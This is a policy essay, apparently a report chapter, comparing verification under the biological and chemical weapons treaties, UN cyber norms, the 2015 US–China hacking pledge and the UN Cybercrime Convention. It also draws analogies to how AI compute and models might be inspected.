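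The Obama administration also declined to revive the talks, arguing that a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification, as Tucker recounts in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*. The Bush administration's hostility to treaties therefore cannot fully explain the American position. The protocol might also have failed even with American support. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to delete the protections for commercial secrets and abolish the groups through which exporting countries coordinate controls on sensitive technology.

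### The talks in 2026

Members did not return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the BWC. It operates by consensus, so any state can block its report. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes a second working group, not inspections. The new group would develop verification measures and report in time for a conference that members expect to hold in 2032. The measures would have to produce credible evidence without harming national security or intellectual property. The protocol failed over the same problem in 2001.

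By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That agreement is provisional until they accept the whole document. Export controls remain one of the hardest issues. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological technology and others that want to keep the right to refuse sales.

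CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that objected in recent sessions to the general direction of the draft. But the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" and was sometimes alone in opposing other passages. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system for verifying the BWC, as Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors* reports. The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if that session ends without agreement.

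### How chemical inspections work

The CWC took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for use as a weapon, but inspections focus on listed substances. The strictest list covers agents with almost no civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may keep no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Other lists cover chemicals that also have industrial uses, and governments must declare the plants that handle them above set amounts. They must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some could switch to making weapons.

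Inspectors compare a plant with its declaration and look for signs of banned production. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of several thousand. They regularly visited every plant handling the more dangerous chemicals. For most of the others, the OPCW picks sites partly at random, much as inspectors under the biological protocol would have done. Mahley's contrast between the protocol and regular chemical inspections of every relevant plant was therefore accurate only for plants handling the more dangerous chemicals.

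Managed access lets a host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. During the most intrusive inspections, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. OPCW instruments have a mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so a company's other compounds stay secret. AI inspections would need something similar, a digital version of the covers placed over warheads during inspections. The OPCW mode works because inspectors know in advance which chemicals they are looking for.

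A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of the request. The accused state cannot refuse, but it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them past the site's perimeter.

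No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accused state could move a small quantity of a chemical in four and a half days, and a search that found nothing would help to clear it. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and could expect a challenge in return. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can show that it does.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. The treaty's final deadline was 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

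### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But the declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued.

OPCW teams established from samples, medical records and interviews that attackers had used sarin or chlorine in a series of incidents. At first the teams had no mandate to name the attackers. A joint investigation with the UN had that mandate, and it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the investigation's renewal in the Security Council.

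Russia could not do the same in The Hague, where a two-thirds majority is enough. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the OPCW could not arrest anyone or force the government to give up what it had hidden. OPCW teams gained access to suspected undeclared sites only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

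In March 2018 a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and reported that it was very pure, but did not establish who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. In 2020 OPCW laboratories found another Novichok in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Members had added some Novichoks to the treaty's lists after Salisbury, but not the one found in Navalny's samples.

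The OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes only months before the Salisbury attack. A poisoner needs a tiny fraction of a gram, so inspectors who can account for a national stockpile may have no way to find an amount that small.

### Which side AI falls on

An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons to use them on a battlefield. But germs multiply, so a state can keep a small culture and grow more when needed. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

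Chemical production is also easier to see. Mahley explained that, for economic reasons, the ingredients for chemical weapons are concentrated in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself, whereas an undeclared fermenter could be used to make almost anything.

Banned work also resembles permitted work more closely in biology than in chemistry. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb, and the difference is largely what its government intends. Sarin, by contrast, has almost no peaceful use. Chlorine is an exception, because cities use it to purify water, and it was the chemical Syria could most easily keep using after giving up its declared stockpile.

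Commercial interests, as well as technology, help explain why only the chemical ban has inspections. The American chemical industry helped to design the CWC's inspections and supported ratification, while drug companies resisted the biological protocol. With different commercial interests, the biological ban might have gained at least a modest system of visits, but inspectors probably still would have needed a defector to find Biopreparat.

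For verification, AI hardware mostly resembles chemical weapons rather than biological ones. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computing power used to train AI models is detectable, because large training runs need a lot of electricity and equipment. It can also be counted, and exporters can restrict access to the chips. But, as with fermenters, the same chips can be used for prohibited or permitted work. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

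AI software is more like biological weapons than chemical ones. People can copy a trained model much as they can grow more bacteria from a culture, and its harmful and harmless uses may draw on the same abilities. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no equivalent test can reliably show in advance what harm an AI system might do. The OPCW's method of displaying only matches with a list would be hard to apply to AI, because nobody has a list of the patterns inside a model that make it dangerous.

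Baker and colleagues try to keep AI open to inspection, as chemical weapons are, by limiting verification to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors could start with the hardware and then test the models, data and code. That limit may become less useful over time. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and training spread across many sites among the main threats to rules based on computing power. If a dangerous model comes to need only a few chips, inspectors will face the problem Mahley described in 2001, that there are too many capable sites to declare or visit.

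## Cyber norms at the United Nations and the 2015 US–China pledge

Cyber weapons are the most extreme case of the problem Mahley described, because any office with skilled people and ordinary computers can make them. Governments have therefore focused mostly on rules about behaviour, such as which targets state hackers should leave alone and what a government owes other countries when attacks come from its territory. The United Nations has worked on such rules since 1998. In 2015 the United States and China made a narrower deal, one of the few cyber agreements whose effect anyone has tried to measure.

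### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia brought cybersecurity to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Its early proposals included a ban on especially dangerous "information weapons". Other governments preferred voluntary rules. *Chapter 6. International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, describes that disagreement as still unresolved.

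The General Assembly gave the work to groups of government-nominated experts. Meyer (2026) explains in *Global Cyber Security* that these groups of 15 to 20 people usually met in private for a couple of years and issued a report only if everyone agreed. The first group failed in 2005, but later groups issued reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. interface's *The UN’s New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* recounts that in 2013 the experts affirmed for the first time that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed by consensus.

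Three of the eleven deal most directly with attacks:

- **Critical infrastructure.** A state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or impairs its service to the public. The norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", which leaves room for attacks on lawful targets in wartime.
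- **Emergency response teams.** These are the specialists who contain and repair cyber incidents. A state should not harm another country's teams or use its own to attack others.
- **Territory.** A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts by cyber means. Guidance from 2021 explains that governments need not monitor every network, but should take reasonable steps once they know of such an act.

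Most of the other norms concern cooperation and self-protection. States should secure their own infrastructure, help others whose infrastructure is under attack, report software flaws responsibly and consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident.

The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report, largely because its members disagreed about how the laws of self-defence and war apply to cyber operations. In 2018 the General Assembly created two competing bodies: another expert group, which the United States wanted, and a working group open to every member state, which Russia wanted. Both issued reports in 2021 that kept the eleven norms. A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. It set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident and agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

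### Existing law or a new treaty

The United States, the European Union, Japan and many other governments hold that international law already covers what states do in cyberspace, and that states should follow the existing norms. Russia wants a UN convention on international information security. China and Iran want additional norms, and Cuba wants a treaty.

The two camps also define the subject differently. Western governments mostly mean protecting computers and networks, while Russia and China speak of information security, which also covers threats from what people read and watch.

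That difference was plain in the draft code of conduct that Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent to the General Assembly in 2011. States adopting it would have promised not to use networks for hostile acts, and to cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the four in submitting a revised draft in January 2015. It dropped the cultural phrase and recognised that people have the same rights online as offline, subject to restrictions for purposes such as national security and public order. It still included a promise not to use networks to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or undermine their stability.

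Western governments feared that such language would give censorship international approval. The code was voluntary, like the eleven norms, so they can't have objected only to binding rules. They accepted the eleven norms later that year, alongside Russia and China, probably because those norms mostly concern damage to systems and barely address content.

Supporters of binding rules make several arguments that don't depend on censorship. Cuba made some of them in July 2026, according to a machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026). It argued that voluntary norms depend on each government's political will, that attacks have grown every year despite the norms, and that the norms lack universal acceptance because small expert groups wrote them. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT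 security* reports that other treaty supporters think cyberspace is too unusual for existing law to cover. Some states also object to discussing how the law of war applies, because they say that would tacitly accept war in cyberspace.

Western governments reply that states already use digital technologies in armed conflicts, where humanitarian law should protect civilians. The United States, Canada and Australia made this argument when they opposed a reference to using the technologies for "exclusively peaceful purposes", according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*. Opponents of a treaty also say that negotiating one would cause confusion and set back progress. Israel called the attempt premature while states still disagree on key concepts.

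Ukraine's delegate responded to the case for a treaty by pointing out that the UN Charter is legally binding and Russia has breached it anyway. This is a good argument against the idea that legal force alone produces compliance, but it would apply equally to every treaty. A treaty can also create inspectors and procedures, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Cuba called for permanent monitoring and suggested starting from the indicators in a cybersecurity index kept by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. That index mainly measures how well countries prepare and defend themselves, so a government could score highly on it while attacking its neighbours.

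The two camps' interests reinforce their difference in values, and each favours the rules that would restrain the other side more. A broad ban on military cyber operations would deprive the United States of some of the most advanced capabilities in the world. A rule against destabilising information would help the Russian and Chinese governments stay in power.

### The Global Mechanism's first session

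The Global Mechanism holds a plenary each year and a review conference every five years. It also has two thematic groups meant to give experts time for detailed work, one on specific security challenges and one on helping countries build their defences. Russia had wanted only plenaries, while France and the EU had pushed for working groups. Some governments worried that a group devoted to international law would become a platform for Russia's proposed convention, according to interface, and the final design has no such group.

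Russia and its partners kept a veto because the Mechanism decides by consensus. In March 2026 members could not adopt an agenda. They adopted one on 20 July, the first day of the first substantive session in New York, and it also covers 2027. They still disagreed about whether the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, could appoint the diplomats who will lead the thematic groups. China objected that letting the chair pick the topics with the most support would turn consensus into a kind of voting.

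Many outside experts could not take part. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied. A single state could block an organisation without giving a reason, and states in both camps did so. Italy complained that Russia had objected to four organisations, and Estonia blocked the Russian company Positive Technologies, which it accused of supporting Russian cyber operations.

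When delegates debated the norms on 21 July, the Pacific island states, the EU, South Korea, Switzerland and many others wanted to carry out the existing eleven first. Several small states gave practical reasons. Kiribati said it lacked the diplomats and experts for an open-ended renegotiation. Tonga described how ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, had encrypted its national health information system the year before. Botswana thought the lack of equipment and skills in developing countries mattered more than the argument over old and new norms.

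Iran replied that work to carry out the existing norms had advanced while nobody had set up a process for writing new ones, although the Mechanism's mandate allows for both. It asked the chair to compile every proposal into one draft. It also accused the United States and Israel of cyber operations against its critical infrastructure during their military attacks on the country. Brazil saw no conflict between carrying out existing norms and writing new ones, which it was open to if everyone agreed.

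China asked for new norms on four subjects, including AI. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate called for a "barrier" for frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, to guard against security and geopolitical risks. Türkiye had made a more detailed proposal the day before, according to the transcript. It suggested voluntary norms for developing and deploying highly capable models, limits on access to their most sensitive capabilities, and a system for sharing information about incidents involving AI. The Turkish delegate worried that criminals and terrorists could soon do what only a few highly capable groups could do before.

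Switzerland agreed that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated, and that hackers were already using it for autonomous operations. But it saw no need for new norms, because the existing ones don't refer to any particular technology. A rule against damaging a power grid applies whether a person or an AI model finds the way in. Estonia said the Mechanism should discuss how AI changes cyber threats but was not the place to negotiate rules for AI itself.

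Switzerland's argument works for attacks that a state orders, but less well for Türkiye's concern about who can obtain a dangerous model. None of the eleven norms calls for governments to restrict products that their companies sell. EU Cyber Direct also points out that norms written for conduct directed by people are hard to apply to the forms of autonomy that AI introduces. If a company's AI agent broke into a foreign network without a government order, the norm on territory would be the most relevant. But that norm applies only when the government knows what is happening, and the agent could finish before any official heard about it.

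The two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. López also co-chairs a separate UN dialogue on AI governance, so she is well placed to link the two sets of talks, though governments are not obliged to link them.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Vanuatu asked in July what the norms require in practice and how anyone can know that states are meeting them. A government can easily show that it has an emergency response team, a cybersecurity law and a procedure for reporting software flaws. The EU published a paper describing its own arrangements, and the Netherlands proposed that other states report in the same way. Meyer describes a proposal for states to review one another, on the model of the UN Human Rights Council. All of this would document how well governments protect themselves, but not whether they refrain from attacking others.

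A state can't verify restraint by counting cyber weapons, because their owner can copy the code freely and store it anywhere. Many of the best ones exploit a flaw that the software's maker hasn't found. Inspectors who saw such a weapon would learn about the flaw, and their government could repair its own systems or use the flaw itself. New START inspectors could count a covered warhead without making it useless. No one has found an equivalent cover for a cyber weapon, so the trade-off between transparency and security leaves almost no room for inspection.

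Hackers' actions don't reliably show their purpose either. Whether they want to spy on an electricity company or cut the power, they must first get into its network, obtain passwords and learn how its systems connect. A defender who finds them at that stage may be unable to tell which they intend, and the government that sent them may not have decided yet.

The defender must also establish who the intruder was. Investigators compare the intruder's code, servers and working habits with those in earlier cases. A careful attacker can fake some of these clues. The Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea wrote their software to look like North Korea's, according to American prosecutors. Attackers also route their traffic through other countries. Switzerland told the July session that they often use rented servers and hijacked household devices, so the country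 an attack appears to come from may have had nothing to do with it.

The best evidence of who carried out a cyberattack often comes from spying on the hackers. Dutch intelligence officers reportedly broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and used a security camera to watch people enter its office. Governments rarely reveal such sources to convince others, because the hackers would then cut off the access. Private security companies publish more, but they have customers to protect and products to sell, and they see only part of the internet. The accused state can dismiss both kinds of evidence, and Cuba goes further, saying that governments invent attributions to justify hostile acts.

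Even good technical evidence may not show that a government is responsible for an attack. Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Tolerating a criminal gang doesn't make a state responsible for what the gang does, although it may breach the norm on territory. The EU told the July session that some governments now use such groups as proxies so they can deny involvement. The week before, the EU and Britain had jointly imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence officers and on companies and criminals that they accused of working with Russia's security services.

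Cuba wanted an unbiased multilateral body to establish where cyberattacks come from. In 2018, the OPCW's members gave its investigators the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, but that decision needed only a two-thirds vote. The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state that expected to be a suspect could block such a body. The major cyber powers would also have to share secret evidence with it or let it decide without that evidence.

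### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the eleven norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. If the charges are right, Russia broke the norm on critical infrastructure. Two Chinese campaigns against the United States are harder to judge.

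Microsoft disclosed the first, Volt Typhoon, in May 2023. The following February, American agencies and their allies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The hackers were hard to spot because they used administrative tools already on the victims' computers. They also hid their traffic by sending it through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. The agencies concluded that the targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war with the United States. China denied involvement, and a Chinese government agency blamed a ransomware gang.

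Meyer cites malware in rivals' power grids and water systems as evidence that states often ignore the norms. But the text forbids activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its service, and Volt Typhoon is not known to have interrupted anyone's power or water. On a literal reading, China could have prepared an attack without breaking the norm. Such access arguably has little use except in a future violation, but the same is true of many weapons that states may lawfully own. A state that plans to attack only in a war may also expect to claim that the attack is lawful.

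The gap suits more than one government. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed disruptive code inside Russia's electricity grid. A norm against preparing such attacks would require Washington to give up an option it apparently values, and neither country could check that the other had removed all such code.

Salt Typhoon, which became public in 2024, was espionage. Hackers whom the United States linked to Chinese intelligence broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. They collected records of who had called whom, listened to some politicians' calls and gained access to the systems that companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025 the FBI had found victims in about 80 countries.

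The eleven norms don't forbid spying. Under one of them, states should respect human rights online, including privacy, but governments have not treated it as a ban on foreign intelligence. International law has no general ban on spying either, though some spying methods may break other rules. American officials could call Salt Typhoon dangerous and impose sanctions over it, as they did on a Chinese company in January 2025, but they would have struggled to show that it broke any of the norms.

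China proposed a stricter rule in July 2026. Its delegate said states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or steal key data from it. If telecommunications networks counted as critical infrastructure, that rule would seem to forbid much of what Salt Typhoon did. It would also forbid similar American operations. Neither government has offered a way to check compliance.

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

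American officials have long accepted that governments spy on one another. In 2015 they discovered that hackers, whom they linked to China, had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. US officials did, however, consider it illegitimate to steal a company's designs and give them to its competitors.

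China had never explicitly accepted that distinction, which favored the United States. American intelligence agencies say they don't steal secrets for American firms, so a ban would hardly constrain them. But in China the state owns many large companies, and the government treats industrial progress as part of national security.

The Obama administration pressured China before the two countries reached an agreement. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a trade union. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers and on companies that benefited from their thefts. By that August, weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit, officials were telling reporters that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese firms.

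On 25 September 2015 the US and Chinese presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up a hotline and twice-yearly meetings of ministers. The pledge was not legally binding and did not restrict other espionage. It did not provide for inspections, so the United States had to judge compliance from its own intelligence and from what victims and security companies found. In November the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed the same norm.

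The first reports were discouraging. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. Five were technology firms and two were drug companies. CrowdStrike said it had stopped the intrusions, so we can only infer what the hackers would have taken.

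FireEye, another American security company, published a longer record in June 2016. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests, and counted the networks they had entered since early 2013. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The number active in a given month fell from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten by mid-2016.

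The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. FireEye pointed to several possible causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under tighter control. An anti-corruption campaign was making it riskier for officers to sell their skills privately. The United States had also begun to expose and prosecute Chinese hackers, and it first charged military officers just before the decline began.

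Hackers may also have become harder to detect. Suppose FireEye noticed half of all intrusions in 2013 but only a tenth in 2016. If detected cases fell from 60 to six, real cases would have fallen from 120 to 60, a drop of half rather than nine-tenths. FireEye thought the remaining operations were more focused and still successful. Its count is also a limited test of the pledge because it included every kind of compromise. The pledge permitted breaking into a network to learn about a fighter aircraft, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer build a cheaper copy of a civilian product, and the two kinds of intrusion can look identical from inside the victim's network.

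Most plausibly, American pressure and Chinese military reform both reduced the hacking, and the pledge gave Xi a respectable way to continue a change that already suited him. The pledge may also have kept the number of intrusions low for a while, but FireEye's data isn't enough to determine how much of the later decline would have happened without it.

American officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese intrusions into commercial networks had continued. That report was the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the administration had a motive for a harsh finding. Criminal cases supplied more specific evidence. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security firm with hacking several companies and stealing from one of them, the navigation company Trimble, within about six months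 of the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering those thefts, although private researchers had linked the firm to China's Ministry of State Security.

In December 2018 the Justice Department made that connection when it charged two men with working alongside the ministry in a campaign that stole data from more than 45 technology companies and continued into 2018. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the thefts violated China's commitment, and Britain, which had a similar agreement with Beijing, joined the accusation. China called the charges fabricated. The two men never stood trial, and the pledge had created no neutral body to examine the evidence.

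## The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime concerns criminals, whereas the eleven norms and the 2015 pledge concern what governments do in cyberspace. It is a legally binding treaty under which states outlaw the same acts and help each other's police collect evidence. Governments disagree about what should be a crime, especially when it involves something a person has written, and they argued about this throughout the negotiations.

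### A Russian proposal and a European rival

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an earlier cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, in 2001. Countries outside Europe can join it, and *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that 83 countries had signed on by May 2026. Russia had helped negotiate the treaty but rejected it over one provision, which lets police obtain data stored in another member country if someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees. Russia said this weakened a state's control over evidence on its own territory.

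China and India also stayed out of the Budapest Convention. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that many people in developing countries saw it as a European treaty that did not represent them. Russia appealed to that feeling. In 2017 it sent the General Assembly its own draft, and in December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations.

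The Russian draft covered almost any offence involving technology, including the use of digital data to mislead people and incitement to "extremist" activities. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia also wanted to cover "discrediting the authorities". Western governments had opposed a new treaty but joined the talks to influence the text. The number of crimes fell from nearly 30 in the negotiating document of November 2022 to a dozen in the draft of May 2023, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security.

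At the negotiating committee's last session, in August 2024, 23 states, including Russia and India, voted to delete a clause against using the treaty to suppress human rights. The proposal failed, and the committee adopted the text. The General Assembly approved it by consensus on 24 December 2024. In October 2025, 71 states and the EU signed it in Hanoi.

### Which crimes the treaty covers

The final text of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) requires members to outlaw eleven kinds of conduct. Five are attacks on computers and data, such as hacking and intercepting private messages. The others are forgery, online theft and fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming a child for abuse, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds. None covers criticising a government, spreading false news or promoting extremism.

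Even this short list caused a dispute about values. Qatar ratified the convention in February 2026 but refused to be bound by the three articles on sexual offences. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces Qatar's explanation that the articles contradict Islamic law, Qatari legislation and the country's "social and cultural values". Qatar did not elaborate, but it may have objected because the article on intimate images covers only sharing without consent, which could seem to imply that sharing with consent is acceptable. But members may pass stricter laws than the treaty requires, so Qatar could have accepted the article and banned both kinds of sharing.

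Security researchers also worry about article 7, which makes it a crime to enter a computer system "without right". Each state decides whether to require a dishonest motive as well, and Azerbaijan has chosen to do so. In a state that doesn't, someone who enters a system without permission to report a flaw could be prosecuted.

### Evidence for any serious crime

Many governments cared more about evidence than about the list of crimes. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, conclude that the wish to collect and share electronic evidence drove the negotiations. An ordinary request for evidence held abroad can take months or years, by which time the data may be gone. Under the convention, each state must keep a contact point open day and night and be able to order a company to preserve data while another state prepares a formal request.

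These duties extend well beyond the eleven crimes. Members must also help each other obtain electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which article 2 defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. This is useful because a murder case, for example, may depend on messages stored in another country. But the definition is based only on the penalty, so each legislature decides which crimes count as serious. FIRE, an American free-speech group, warns that a government could raise the penalty for criticising it to qualify for foreign help.

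A reader of FIRE's article replied that the UN's convention on organised crime already has a similar rule. That treaty uses the same four-year threshold, but its duty to help generally applies only to cross-border crimes involving an organised group, which would exclude most lone critics of a government. The Budapest Convention is a better precedent, because its members help each other collect electronic evidence of any criminal offence, however minor. The critics therefore object more to the governments that could use the rule than to its breadth.

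Under article 40, the requesting state may also require the other state to keep the request secret, except where carrying it out makes disclosure necessary. Police have reason to want this, because a suspect who hears of the request may delete evidence. But article 24 lists a right to an effective remedy among the safeguards, and people can't challenge a request they never learn about.

The other safeguards rely heavily on national law. Members must apply the convention in line with their obligations under international human rights law, and their investigative powers must be proportionate. Independent review is required only "as appropriate" and takes place inside the country concerned. A state need not hand over personal data if doing so would break its own data protection laws.

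### A request for a blogger's emails

Suppose a blogger in state A writes that the president takes bribes. Insulting the president carries a sentence of up to five years there. State A's police want the blogger's emails, which a company stores in state B, where the post is protected speech. Both states belong to the convention, and they have no other treaty on legal assistance.

A can use the convention because five years is above the four-year threshold. It first asks B to preserve the emails under article 42. B can't refuse just because the post is legal in B, unless it has reserved the right to do so. B can refuse if helping would harm its essential interests, if its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that A is punishing the blogger for political opinions. Otherwise B has the emails preserved for at least 60 days,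 but A can't read them yet.

A then asks for the emails themselves. Article 40(8) lets B refuse for lack of dual criminality, because the conduct is not a crime in B. Article 35 bases that test on what the blogger did, so A can't meet it by relabelling the post as extremism. B may also refuse on the grounds of its essential interests or the blogger's political opinions, but it must give reasons for any refusal.

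B can therefore protect the blogger, but article 40(8) also allows it to help A. A court in B might block the transfer on human rights grounds. If no court does, the convention gives the blogger no international body to complain to.

Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| Change to the example | Deciding article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum sentence in A is three years | 2(h), 35 | B has no duty to share evidence |
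| Insulting a president is also a crime in B | 40(1), 40(8) | B must normally help, unless another ground for refusal applies |
| A accuses the blogger of hacking an official's account | 7, 40(22) | B must normally help, unless it has substantial grounds to suspect a political motive |
| A and B already have a legal assistance treaty | 40(7) | That treaty's rules on refusal normally apply instead |

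The critics' case is strongest in the second row, because two governments that both jail dissidents have little reason to refuse each other's requests. In the third row, B has to judge the accusation from A's summary of the facts. A may not use the emails in a different case without B's consent, but B has no inspectors to check whether A complies.

### Arguments for and against joining

Supporters of the convention want a channel that any country can use to share evidence. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) reports that Indonesia lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling in 2025, and that scam syndicates exploit slow requests for evidence by moving money and destroying servers. Many developing countries also lack laws that let police preserve or search electronic data, and the convention would push them to pass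 such laws.

The convention could also make it harder for governments to shelter hackers. A member can refuse to extradite its own citizens, but if citizenship is its only reason, it must put the case to its own prosecutors when the country seeking extradition asks. But nobody can make those prosecutors bring charges, so a government could still protect criminal gangs that it uses as proxies.

The main argument against joining is that the treaty could involve democracies in other governments' repression. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, argues that Russia could use the treaty to force Washington to go along with its demands or even assist with them. The blogger example suggests that "force" is too strong, since states have broad grounds for refusing requests. The risk is greater in countries with weak courts,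 or where officials handle many requests and don't look closely at each one.

FIRE also points to new cybercrime legislation in countries that have signed the treaty. Malaysia's parliament passed a bill with up to seven years in prison for some manipulated content, and a Namibian draft would punish "cyberbullying" with up to ten. Both maximum sentences are above the four-year threshold. But FIRE doesn't show that the treaty caused either bill, and governments were passing such laws long before it existed.

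Technology companies have objected too. Nick Ashton-Hart, who represented a group of them in the talks, called the treaty "a secret data access system" on a Lawfare podcast. He also argued that governments could expect little cooperation from data-holding companies that consider the treaty harmful. Some firms fear that deleting users' posts could count as criminal interference with data. Deletion is an offence only if it is done "without right", so a company following its own terms of service should have a defence, at least where courts are independent.

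Propp and Kennedy-Mayo find the new treaty's safeguards stronger than those in the UN's earlier treaties on organised crime and corruption. They also report the Council of Europe's view that the treaty is narrow, is largely consistent with the Budapest Convention and has the minimum safeguards needed for cooperation. That view carries some weight because the Council runs the Budapest Convention, a rival treaty, and so had reason to be critical.

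The treaty's practical value depends heavily on the United States, where companies store most of the data that foreign police want. The United States has not signed the treaty, but it has not ruled out signing. If it does not join, requests to American companies will have to go through some other agreement, and many developing countries will gain much less than they hoped. Pavlova and colleagues add that the United States has cut funding for training in cyber investigations, and that such training was another reason poorer countries supported the treaty.

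### Why nobody independent will check

The convention leaves review to a conference of its members, which must meet within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members must report on their laws and practices as the conference requires, and the conference may set up a review mechanism if it thinks one necessary. The convention does not create inspectors or an independent committee of experts.

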